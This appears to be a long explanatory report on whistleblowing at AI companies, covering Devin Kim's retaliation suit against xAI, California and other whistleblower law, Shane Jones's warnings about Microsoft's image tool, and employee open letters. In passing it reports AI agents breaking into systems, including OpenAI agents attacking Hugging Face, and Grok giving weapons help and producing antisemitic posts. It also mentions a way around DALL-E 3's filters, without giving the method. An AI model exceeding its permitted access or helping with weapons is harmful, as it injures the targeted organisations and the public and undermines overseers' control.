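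Ba may also have had a personal motive. Kim was briefing Musk directly, and Musk apparently doubted Ba's grasp of testing. A manager who feels that a subordinate is making him look incompetent might want to get rid of that person even if their work had nothing to do with safety. But this motive would not clearly help xAI, since Kim's safety reports would be part of the reason Ba looked bad.

### Musk's part in the dispute

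Kim presents Musk as wanting xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and Ba as ignoring him. But Kim also cites Musk's aim of making the models reject anything "woke", and says Musk did not answer his plea for reinstatement.

These claims are compatible, since Musk could have wanted both good weapons tests and a change in Grok's politics. But if Kim is right about the July posts, Kim cannot easily blame Ba alone, because the instructions served Musk's goal of changing Grok's politics. A complaint about political slant at xAI could therefore mean asking Musk to reconsider that goal.

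Musk's silence is weak evidence. He may never have read a message that arrived late at night, or he may have asked someone else to deal with it. But by Kim's account, Musk had met him three days earlier and had intervened against Ba over Grok Code 1 about a month before. Kim does not describe any similar intervention to save his job. Musk's support seems to have given Kim access but not much protection from his supervisor.

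### How independent is Hendrycks?

Hendrycks may be Kim's best witness. He heard several of the warnings, worked on the bias study, allegedly joined part of the dismissal meeting by phone and spoke to Ba afterwards.

Hendrycks is also executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that appointed Kim president on 2 June 2026, a week before the lawsuit. In the center's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), Hendrycks praises Kim's technical and operational leadership. The announcement describes Kim's work at xAI without mentioning a dismissal.

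xAI's lawyers would probably use this relationship to question Hendrycks's testimony. But he allegedly defended Kim almost nine months before the appointment, so he could hardly have done so to protect his organisation's president. A better objection is that the safety project was also his own. When Ba said it was not working out, Hendrycks had reason to take the criticism personally.

The appointment suggests that Hendrycks thinks highly of Kim, which is some evidence that Kim wasn't bad at safety work. Testimony from Paster, Zhang or Lim would carry more weight, because none of them has a publicly known link to Kim's new employer. Ba left xAI in February 2026 and now teaches at the University of Toronto, according to Mint, so he may have less reason than before to defend the company.

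Kim filed his lawsuit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity could be especially damaging. His lawyers may have chosen the date for that reason, but that would not make his account less likely to be true.

### Records that could settle the dispute

The most valuable record would show when Ba decided to dismiss Kim. If Ba asked human resources to prepare the paperwork in July, the August report and the meeting with Musk could not have caused the dismissal, although earlier warnings still might have. If he first raised the dismissal over the weekend of 13 September, Kim's account would look much stronger. Ba's messages from those days could also show whether he knew about the meeting or the demonstration, and what he thought was wrong with the project.

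The August report would show what Kim told the company. It should contain his method and results, and perhaps a warning that Grok's behaviour could break the law. The legal department's reply would show whether anyone took the report seriously, although xAI might argue that communications with its lawyers are confidential.

xAI would need to produce evidence of its own if it claims that Kim performed badly. Criticism of the project that Ba wrote before September would be far more convincing than criticism written after the lawsuit. The company could also show whether it dismissed other people that week, or treated other unsuccessful researchers in the same way. The vesting schedule for Kim's equity would help to test his claim about money. A large grant due within days would give xAI a motive that one due a year later would not.

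The cause of the July posts is a separate question. The history of Grok's instructions could resolve most of it, and should show who wrote the line about politically correct people, when xAI removed it and whether anyone restored it on purpose. The results of xAI's experiments would show how much that line contributed to the posts.

Kim's case could end up in arbitration, a private process outside the courts. That happened to Joel Soileau, another former employee, who sued SpaceX in a California state court. The company moved his case to federal court, where the judge sent it to arbitration in an *Order Denying Motion to Remand*. Kim's lawyers have demanded a jury trial and do not mention an arbitration agreement. If Kim signed one and a court enforces it, an arbitrator could decide whether Ba retaliated against him, and the August report might never become public.

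## Legal protection against retaliation, and what it leaves out

Whoever hears Kim's case will have to decide whether California law protected his warnings and whether those warnings contributed to his dismissal, but not whether Grok was biased. An employee still drafting a memo has reason to consider both questions, because the law can treat two warnings about the same fault very differently.

### Which reports California protects

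Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for reporting information if she has reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) covers reports to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to another employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The engineer with the CVs could therefore report internally, to her team lead or the legal department. The text does not list a friend on another team or a journalist.

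Employees can be protected from retaliation even when they are wrong about the law. Ettinger (2025) describes an employee who accused Green Thumb Produce of breaking the Equal Pay Act because it paid him less than colleagues for similar work. The act covers only pay gaps linked to sex, race or ethnicity, but a jury still found for him, and an appeal court upheld his whistleblower claim in December 2025. Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California* explains that the mistake must be reasonable and concern a law that exists. Similarly, an engineer who misapplied the four-fifths rule to a paired-prompt test might keep her protection, because she would have misread a real rule about hiring.

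The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024), the standard jury instruction in these cases, allows a report to qualify even if finding such faults is the employee's job or the employer already knew about the fault. This matters for AI testers because their managers could otherwise argue that the testers were only doing their work. According to the accompanying notes, the employee need not have told the employer which law they had in mind.

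But the instruction excludes reports of policies that an employee believes are merely unwise or wasteful, and many safety warnings at AI developers are close to being reports of that kind. "We should not launch until the gap closes" is only an opinion about risk, so if the engineer believes that someone is breaking the law, her memo should say so.

The developer's customer may be the one breaking the law. The Judicial Council cites a 2013 decision holding that section 1102.5 also covers reports about third parties such as contractors. A court might extend this to customers, but the engineer would have a stronger case if her employer itself sold the hiring tool.

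The statute has an exception for trade secrets, and a developer might well claim that its unpublished test results qualify. This should not stop the engineer from sending them to the legal department. Copying them to a personal account is much riskier, because it could give the company a separate reason to dismiss her.

Courts also disregard minor slights. A demotion counts as retaliation, but a manager who leaves an employee out of one meeting has probably not broken the law.

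### What each side must prove

Wallen Lawson looked after paint displays in hardware stores for the manufacturer PPG. He alleged that his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the store would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained anonymously to the company's ethics hotline twice and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him. Some months later, PPG dismissed Lawson on the recommendation of the supervisor and the supervisor's boss. PPG had a plausible reason to dismiss him, because he had often missed his sales targets.

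A federal court rejected Lawson's whistleblower claim because he had not shown that his employer's stated reason for firing him was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022), the California Supreme Court ruled that this was the wrong test. Under section 1102.6 of the California Labor Code, an employee has to show only that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

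The ruling helps employees with mixed records. If a manager disliked both an engineer's late work and her memo, the engineer can win without proving that the late work was an excuse.

Employers can still win. The law firm Proskauer describes a case in which an employee called Lampkin proved that his whistleblowing had contributed to a county's action against him. The jury awarded him nothing because it also accepted that the county would have acted the same way anyway, and an appeal court overturned his $450,000 award for fees and costs. SHRM's *Terminated Employee Cannot Bring Whistleblower Retaliation Claim to Trial* describes a 2022 case that Sacramento County won without a trial because it had undisputed evidence of independent reasons for dismissing an analyst.

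An employee who wins her case can recover damages and legal fees. The statute adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which would do little to deter a company that can save far more by dismissing someone before her equity vests.

### The 90-day presumption and Kim's dates

Since January 2024, California has presumed retaliation in some cases where an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report. The enacted text includes this presumption only in section 98.6 and the equal-pay law, although National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) also lists section 1102.5. Section 98.6 covers whistleblowing too, because it protects conduct described in the chapter that contains section 1102.5. Kim is suing under both sections, so he could use the presumption for his section 98.6 claim.

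Without the presumption, an employee has to show a link between her report and her dismissal, which is hard when the employer holds all the messages. The presumption lets her show only that the employer knew about the report and acted within 90 days, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 497* (2023). The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of a legitimate reason. The committee gives the example of a worker caught stealing the day after she complains. The employee must then show that the employer's reason is a pretext.

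For Kim's claim under section 98.6, the law presumes that he was dismissed because of his report, but xAI can answer by giving a credible reason for dismissing him. For his other claim, under section 1102.5, Kim has to prove that link himself before xAI has to meet the higher standard of proof.

He was dismissed on 15 September 2025, 90 days after 17 June. His lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight give only the month for most of his warnings, so the table shows ranges.

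| Alleged warning | Days before dismissal | Within 90 days? | What Kim would still need to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help, to Hendrycks, January | 227 to 257 | No | The link to his dismissal, without the presumption |
| Bias, to Ba, from June | 106 or fewer | Depends on the date | When he spoke to Ba |
| Weapons help, to Paster, July | 46 to 76 | Yes | That Paster had authority to act on it |
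| Report on racial discrimination, to the legal department and Ba, August | 15 to 45 | Yes | That he reasonably believed xAI was breaking a law |
| Update on the safety project, to Musk, 12 September | 3 | Yes | That he reported a suspected violation, beyond describing his progress |

The presumption fits the August report best, because that report was in writing and Ba allegedly received a copy. A court could presume that xAI dismissed Kim because of the report. The presumption would not establish that Grok discriminated or that Kim had reasonable grounds to think the alleged discrimination was illegal. xAI could rebut it with evidence that Ba had decided to dismiss Kim before August, or that the safety project was failing for reasons unrelated to what Kim had reported.

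The meeting with Musk is closer in time but may be weaker evidence, since Ba may not have known what Kim said there.

Section 1102.5 also bars employers from punishing an employee because they believe he may disclose a violation. Kim's lawyers make this claim, which fits a dismissal in the week of a planned demonstration to xAI's leaders. They would still have to show that Ba expected the demonstration to reveal something illegal.

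The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the presumption because courts already consider timing, and it argued that a gap of 90 days can be too long to imply a motive. The objection has some merit when an employee, like Kim, complains every month. But an employer with honest records from before the complaint should be able to rebut the presumption.

### What SB 53 adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees from retaliation for some warnings about dangers that are not illegal. It took effect at the start of 2026, more than three months after Kim's dismissal, so it is unlikely to help him.

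California's *SB 53* forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act itself. Covered employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The act also bans contracts that prevent such reports.

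Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. This probably includes someone who tests models for weapons help but not an engineer who works on hiring tools, even if she happens to find a weapons problem. The California Legislature also removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, so data raters who work for an outside firm are not covered.

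Because SB 53 is a state statute, section 1102.5 still protects an employee outside this group who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of it. The institute gives three examples of violations: failing to report a critical safety incident, making materially false or misleading statements about the company's safety framework, and not complying with the framework. If a developer promises a weapons test in its framework and then skips it, any employee who finds out and reports it may be protected. Covered status matters most when a model looks dangerous even though the company has kept all its promises.

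*California Labor Code § 1107* (2025) begins its definition of catastrophic risk with "a foreseeable and material risk". A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill put the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Advice that helps someone spread a dangerous pathogen could easily meet that threshold, but advice on a pipe bomb that might kill five people would not.

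The employee doesn't have to prove that the harm will happen. Her company may already have produced some of the evidence she needs. Anthropic, for instance, may have given the model a CB-1 rating. If she shows that the safeguards on such a model fail, the company will struggle to argue that her fear is unreasonable.

Under California law, large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Covered employees can use it if they believe "in good faith" that the danger or violation exists, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Good faith mostly requires honesty, while reasonable cause also requires some evidence. An employee with an honest hunch may therefore be allowed to use the channel and still lose a retaliation case, so it would help her to gather what evidence she can before reporting.

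Companies must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and their response, and send officers and directors quarterly summaries of reports and responses, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The board should learn of her finding from the quarterly summary, though possibly long after the launch.

AIWI points out that OpenAI's January 2026 policy includes an anonymous channel but does not explicitly commit the company to the monthly updates or the quarterly summaries. OpenAI may provide both anyway. Any employee can use the channel for these concerns, but access to it does not make someone a covered employee under the act.

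### How the three harms compare

| Harm | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Hardest thing to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help | Covers a report of a suspected violation, for example of explosives law | Can meet the definition of catastrophic risk | That the danger is large enough, or that the company broke a law |
| Discrimination | Covers a report that someone is breaking an anti-discrimination law | Normally outside the definition | Which law applies, and whether the developer or the customer broke it |
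| Political slant | Covers it only if the slant involves another violation, such as deceiving consumers | Normally outside the definition | A false factual claim by the company |

Kim's case shows that it can be hard to find a law that fits, even for weapons. His lawyers cite a federal statute on explosives and argue that Grok would be giving weapons information to users whom xAI knew, or had reason to know, intended violence. A chatbot company usually knows little about its users' intentions, and the complaint describes no such user. Kim needs only a reasonable belief that there was a violation, but xAI can argue that he was worried about a future danger and had no violation to report.

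On discrimination, Kim's lawyers quote a passage of the California Government Code under which nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. xAI could reply that this passage states a principle and does not prohibit companies from doing anything. That objection would matter less to Kim's separate wrongful dismissal claim, which rests on public policy. The whistleblower claims would be stronger if they cited a law that specifically forbids discrimination by employers or businesses.

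No general American law stops a private company from selling a politically slanted chatbot. Kim's lawyers instead rely on consumer law, arguing that he believed xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate. They cite California's unfair competition law and a provision against claiming that a product has qualities it lacks.

The theory cleverly treats political bias as a question of honesty. A company may sell a conservative or a progressive chatbot, but it may not misrepresent the chatbot's politics. The theory would also cover discrimination if a company advertised equal treatment and knew that its model did not provide it.

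But it needs a specific false claim. Kim's lawyers quote no advertisement and mention only that xAI purports to be developing a "truth-seeking" model, which a court might see as an aspiration that nobody can test. Since developers and researchers disagree about what political neutrality means, xAI could also say that Grok is neutral by the company's own standard. None of the warnings described in the complaint mentions advertising. Kim did not have to name a consumer law when he gave them, but he had to disclose information that he reasonably believed revealed a violation.

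The theory would be much stronger if an employee could report that her company is publishing a false number. Suppose the company advertises that its model scored 95% for even-handedness, but she has an internal result of 70% from the same test on the same version. People can see the discrepancy even if they disagree about what neutrality means.

### Outside California

New York and Illinois protect some warnings that section 1102.5 does not. Since 2022, New York's Labor Law section 740 has also protected employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, names section 740 as a possible basis for suits over AI warnings. Illinois added similar protection in January 2025. In either state, an engineer who warns her supervisor that a model helps people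 make weapons may not need to identify a violation of law, and she does not need to work in a safety role. These provisions offer much less protection to someone who reports discrimination or political bias, because those problems rarely endanger health or safety.

Federal law has more gaps. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that this protection does not extend to those who report only internally. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does cover internal reports of shareholder fraud at listed companies. An employee might use it if her company told investors that a model had passed safety tests when it had failed them.

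As introduced in 2025, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill part of the gap by protecting employees who report serious dangers that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It would also prevent employers from using arbitration agreements to keep retaliation claims out of court. Congress had not passed it by late January 2026, according to AIWI. Until it does, an employee in a state with weak whistleblower laws may have no protection when warning of a danger that doesn't break the law.

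In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and it covers contractors as well as employees. Once someone shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that it acted for justified reasons unrelated to the report. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so the details vary by country.

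In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. The tool only receives reports, so protection from retaliation still comes from the directive and national law. Employees also need a suspected breach to report. This again makes weapons findings easier to report, because the act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks.

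### Agreements that discourage people from reporting

A legal right to report concerns is of little use to employees who think their contracts forbid it. In 2024, OpenAI dropped the lifelong non-disparagement terms that Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to accept.

In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements could penalise staff who raised concerns with federal regulators, and required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which relays a Washington Post report, OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

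That reply addresses only part of the complaint, because a non-disparagement term restricts what someone may say in public, and the whistleblowers mainly objected to restrictions on talking to the government. OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy three months later, and under the current version, employees may go straight to outside authorities. An employee who signed an older agreement should still have a lawyer read it, because a new policy may not cancel every term in an old contract.

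Several laws limit such agreements. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits interfering with a person's efforts to contact the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. However, Debevoise reported in March 2026 that the SEC was giving these cases less priority. Section 1102.5 bans company rules that stop employees from reporting suspected violations to the government or to people in the company who can act on them. Federal law also protects people who disclose a trade secret solely to report a suspected violation of law, if they disclose it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer.

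These protections don't let an employee publish the company's test results. The laws mostly protect reports to particular people, and a confidentiality agreement can still bind her when she talks to anyone else.

### Is it riskier to report internally?

AIWI's figures of over 90% and 95% give internal reporters' share of retaliation cases. Comparing the risks of the two routes also takes the share of all reporters who go internally first:

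relative risk = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

Here s is the share of retaliation cases that involve people who reported internally first, and b is the share of all reporters who did so. A result of 1 means both routes are equally risky, and a result above 1 means reporting internally first is riskier.

| Share of all reporters who go internally first | Relative risk if they are 90% of retaliation cases | Relative risk if they are 95% of retaliation cases |
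|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 98% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Whether reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally depends almost entirely on the share of AI company whistleblowers who report internally, which nobody seems to know. AIWI expects it to be at least as high as the 75% for successful SEC cases. If it is 95%, internal reporting looks no riskier than external reporting, and possibly safer.

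Even the right share would not be conclusive, because retaliation cases are a skewed sample of internal reports. An employee whose manager punishes her for an internal report has a strong reason to contact a regulator or sue, but one whose manager fixes the problem does not. The cases therefore miss most of the internal reports that went well, along with people who suffered retaliation and left quietly with a settlement.

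A fair comparison would follow two groups of employees with similarly serious concerns, one that reported internally and one that reported to a regulator. It would count how many in each group lost their job, pay or responsibilities within a year or two, whether or not they sued. It would also separate named from anonymous reports and record how far each person had already pushed the concern with their manager.

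## Taking the concern outside the company

Suppose the launch lead, the executive and Compliance have all read the engineer's memo, but recruiters are still using the model that marks down CVs because of the applicant's name. The engineer can drop the matter or tell someone outside the company. Another employee might report externally first, because he expects his manager to punish an internal report or because the people who would handle it made the decision he objects to.

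| Route | What it can achieve | Risk to the employee | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | An investigation, sometimes with the power to demand documents | Months without news, while the company guesses who reported | Low, if the agency can keep hazardous details secure |
| Legislator | Questions to the company, a hearing or a new law | Attention from the public, and no power to save her job | The finding can turn into a fight between parties |
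| Journalist | Public pressure within days | Dismissal, or a lawsuit over confidentiality | An article can teach readers how to exploit the fault, and colleagues may come under suspicion |
| Open letter | Proof that many insiders share a concern | Small if the company's leaders sign too, larger if the letter accuses them | Usually low, because letters rarely contain technical details |
| Resignation with a public statement | Wide attention | Lost pay and unvested equity, and possibly a lawsuit | The company loses someone who might have caught the next fault |
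| Quiet resignation | An end to her own part in the work | Lost pay and unvested equity | Nobody outside learns of the fault |

The law protects reports to a regulator much better than statements to the press, but the best route also depends on the type of harm. An agency that enforces employment law can act on discrimination, and its staff can repeat the CV test on the released model. An employee who finds that a model helps with weapons should take the prompts and answers to a government body with specialists who can handle them, and keep them away from journalists, because even a careful article could tell people which model to try.

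Choosing whom to tell about political slant is harder. The politicians most eager to hear about it will probably belong to the party the model treats worse, which makes the finding easy to dismiss as partisan. If a federal agency has bought the model under the rules on ideological neutrality, that agency may be a better choice, since it has a contract to enforce.

### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tried most of these routes. In late 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft used in products including Copilot Designer.

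He told his leadership team on 1 December, and they had him file a report in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The staff who handled it replied the same day that the problem did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts, suggested he tell OpenAI through its website, and closed the case, according to GeekWire. They were looking for attacks on Microsoft's systems, not for products that generated harmful images.

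Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and got no reply. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete it, and he did. He says he asked repeatedly for an explanation over the next month and never got one. OpenAI could have acknowledged his message in the five days before he went public, but that was not long to investigate a flaw.

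In January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. On January 30, Jones wrote to two US senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general. He said Microsoft had known of the weaknesses, and he asked for a government system through which employees of AI companies could report risks without fear of retaliation.

Microsoft replied that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques did not bypass the filters in any of its image products. It also said it had recommended its internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. Jones responded by citing the message that had closed his case on the first day. OpenAI also said it had investigated and that his technique did not bypass its safeguards.

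His next complaint was easier for outsiders to check. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. He reported that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced an unrequested image of a sexually objectified woman. He also listed violence, underage drinking and "political bias" among the harmful content (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). He wanted the product off the market until it was safer. He told the FTC that Microsoft had already refused to withdraw it, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

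By 8 March, Microsoft had blocked several prompts, including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", and the tool refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles. But The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that the tool still produced violent car-crash scenes. Neowin reported that a Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC the company was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls.

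The changes came 14 weeks after his first internal report but only two days after his letters to the FTC and the board, so publicity very likely prompted them. They were also narrow. Blocking both "pro choice" and "pro life" treats the two sides of the abortion debate equally only because it refuses both.

The FTC confirmed receiving his letter and declined to comment further. Microsoft never withdrew the product, though it has updated some safety features, according to AIWI. The group also credits Jones with winning a public acknowledgement from OpenAI, although OpenAI's statement rejected his main claim. AIWI's *Case Studies*, last updated in March 2026, lists him as still working at Microsoft. He had raised his concerns under his own name, and dismissing him during the media coverage would have looked terrible.

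### The "Right to Warn" letter

Three months after Jones wrote to the FTC, 13 current and former AI employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published their letter asking for a "right to warn". They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and few duties to tell governments about risks. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements stop them from speaking. They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not solve this, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

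The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn disagreed with the last point. He said that about 45 states, including California, have public-policy exceptions that should protect an employee with a valid concern about a catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) covers both positions. Kohn may be right about how a court would rule, but employees have to decide whether to speak before they know the ruling. California has since accepted part of the letter's argument and protects some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken.

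The letter made four requests of AI companies, and they have met them unevenly.

| Request | What has happened since | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| End non-disparagement agreements that silence critics | OpenAI dropped its lifelong terms, but Meta has enforced an agreement against a former policy director | Partly |
| Provide anonymous channels that can reach the board and regulators | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they have anonymous channels, but company staff usually handle the reports | Partly |
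| Foster a culture of open criticism | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an employees' letter in 2026, but OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what they had told outsiders | Unclear |
| Do not retaliate against people who go public | OpenAI's policy still lists leaks to the media as misconduct | Mostly not |

Only some of the progress can be credited to the letter, since OpenAI started its anonymous line two months earlier and dropped the lifelong terms after press coverage. AIWI considers the letter a significant influence on California's SB 53, but in its summary of the cases it describes the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and policy as unknown.

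The companies have moved least on the fourth request, which matters most to someone thinking of calling a journalist.

### Anonymous disclosures

Many insiders speak to journalists on condition of anonymity. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected cases from March 2025 to February 2026 and publishes summaries of the 16 it classifies as AI safety concerns. Some of the 16 rely on a single source. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers described requests for child sexual abuse material in Grok's conversations.

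One disclosure touched on discrimination. In August 2025, an anonymous Meta employee exposed a 200-page internal document that let chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and produce some racist content. The company's written rule was stronger evidence than any gap in test scores. Meta confirmed the document and revised it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. Officials seem to have reacted mostly to the part about children.

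In another disclosure relevant to weapons tests, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had shortened its testing times. Testers said that under the old six-month schedule, testing had revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. They also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released.

In one case of political bias, a "rogue employee" reportedly changed Grok's system prompt in May 2025 to promote a conspiracy theory about white genocide. AIWI groups this with the antisemitic posts of that July, and lists an EU summons, a block in Turkey and a cancelled federal contract among the consequences. But anyone on X could read the posts, so most of that reaction would probably have happened without help from insiders.

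AIWI searched for known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. It has published the 16 anonymous cases and six named ones, using public sources. It asked the whistleblowers for comment but did not contact the companies, and it does not explain how it chose the 30 anonymous cases. The categories are also loose. One of the 16 is about delays in building data centres, and another, about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, relies largely on people who gave their names. AIWI attributes six of the 16 to OpenAI and five to xAI, but its list shows seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

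Even a careful selection could not show how often employees have such concerns. The number of published cases depends on four things:

published cases = concerns × share that reach a journalist × share that the journalist prints × share that AIWI selects

If the three shares were 10%, 50% and 50%, the 16 cases would represent 640 concerns. If each share were 80%, the cases would represent about 31. Nobody knows the real shares. The count could also rise because more reporters cover AI, even if employees' concerns stayed the same.

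AIWI points out that the anonymous cases from one year outnumber the named cases it documented from nearly a decade. That comparison partly reflects which cases AIWI chose to publish, since it published only some of those it found. The count also can't show that insiders usually prefer the press, because a search of news reports will mostly find people who spoke to reporters.

Anonymity has limits too. According to a single anonymous source, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read the company's internal messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles, and it searched for matching text to identify who had access to the leaked information. Quoting a memo word for word in an article is therefore riskier for the source than paraphrasing it.

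### "Pacing the Frontier"

An open letter can also have the employer's support. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

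The signatories warned that AI systems that automate AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow that progress if necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that no company wants to slow down alone, so they want neutral rules that bind them all.

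OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have feared their employer, and others may have wanted to avoid online abuse. Rough figures relayed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) suggest that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The rest did not necessarily disagree, since many may never have considered signing.

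The letter refers only to "emerging risks" and does not mention discrimination, political slant or help with weapons. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, complained that the phrase could mean models that hack other companies or machines that wipe out humanity. thezvi thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Both points seem right. A letter that a thousand people and their chief executives can sign is unlikely to include a demand that one company fix a particular fault.

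The letter's effect inside the companies is also hard to see. Sam Altman said the world might have to pace AI development, but he attributed OpenAI's own pause in training to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In a different letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. They were concerned about the military's use of a model, which is a separate problem from a model helping a member of the public make a weapon.

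### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" while he worked at Anthropic. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, he announced his resignation on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He accused both of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety.

Two current Anthropic employees and Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with him. Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither company had responded when *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reported the resignation. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

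Anthropic's delays in November were closer to what Coxon wanted, but they also came after several companies disclosed that their models had carried out break-ins, so it is impossible to separate his influence from other causes.

Coxon warned about superhuman systems that could hack anything and gain real power, and didn't mention discrimination or political slant. His forecast and his judgement of the companies' priorities exposed no dangerous details, but they also gave Anthropic no specific fault to fix. The engineer with the CVs would get far less attention for resigning over an eight-point gap, although her claim would be much easier to check.

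### Should the dispute stay inside?

Companies argue that they need a chance to test a claim before the public hears it, as Microsoft did in Jones's case. The argument is reasonable, because a false alarm can frighten customers and damage colleagues' reputations. Publishing a real flaw can also help people exploit it before the company fixes it. And if every internal memo might end up in a newspaper, staff will write fewer, which would make it harder for the next employee to document a fault.

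Insiders respond that the company decides when a concern has been dealt with, even though it profits from the product, and that customers keep using the model without knowing its faults. This argument is strongest for discrimination in a released model, because the people harmed cannot see that anything is wrong and describing the test does not help anyone make a weapon. Companies have a stronger case for keeping concerns about weapons help internal, because the evidence itself is dangerous.

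| Concern | Route | What followed | Did the route probably matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3's filters, December 2023 | Internal report | Microsoft closed the case the same day | It produced no known fix |
| Copilot Designer's images, March 2024 | Regulator, board and press | Microsoft blocked some prompts within two days | Very likely |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Anonymous source and press | Meta revised the rules | Very likely |
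| The pace of AI research, July 2026 | Open letter | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Yes for the endorsements, unclear for anything else |
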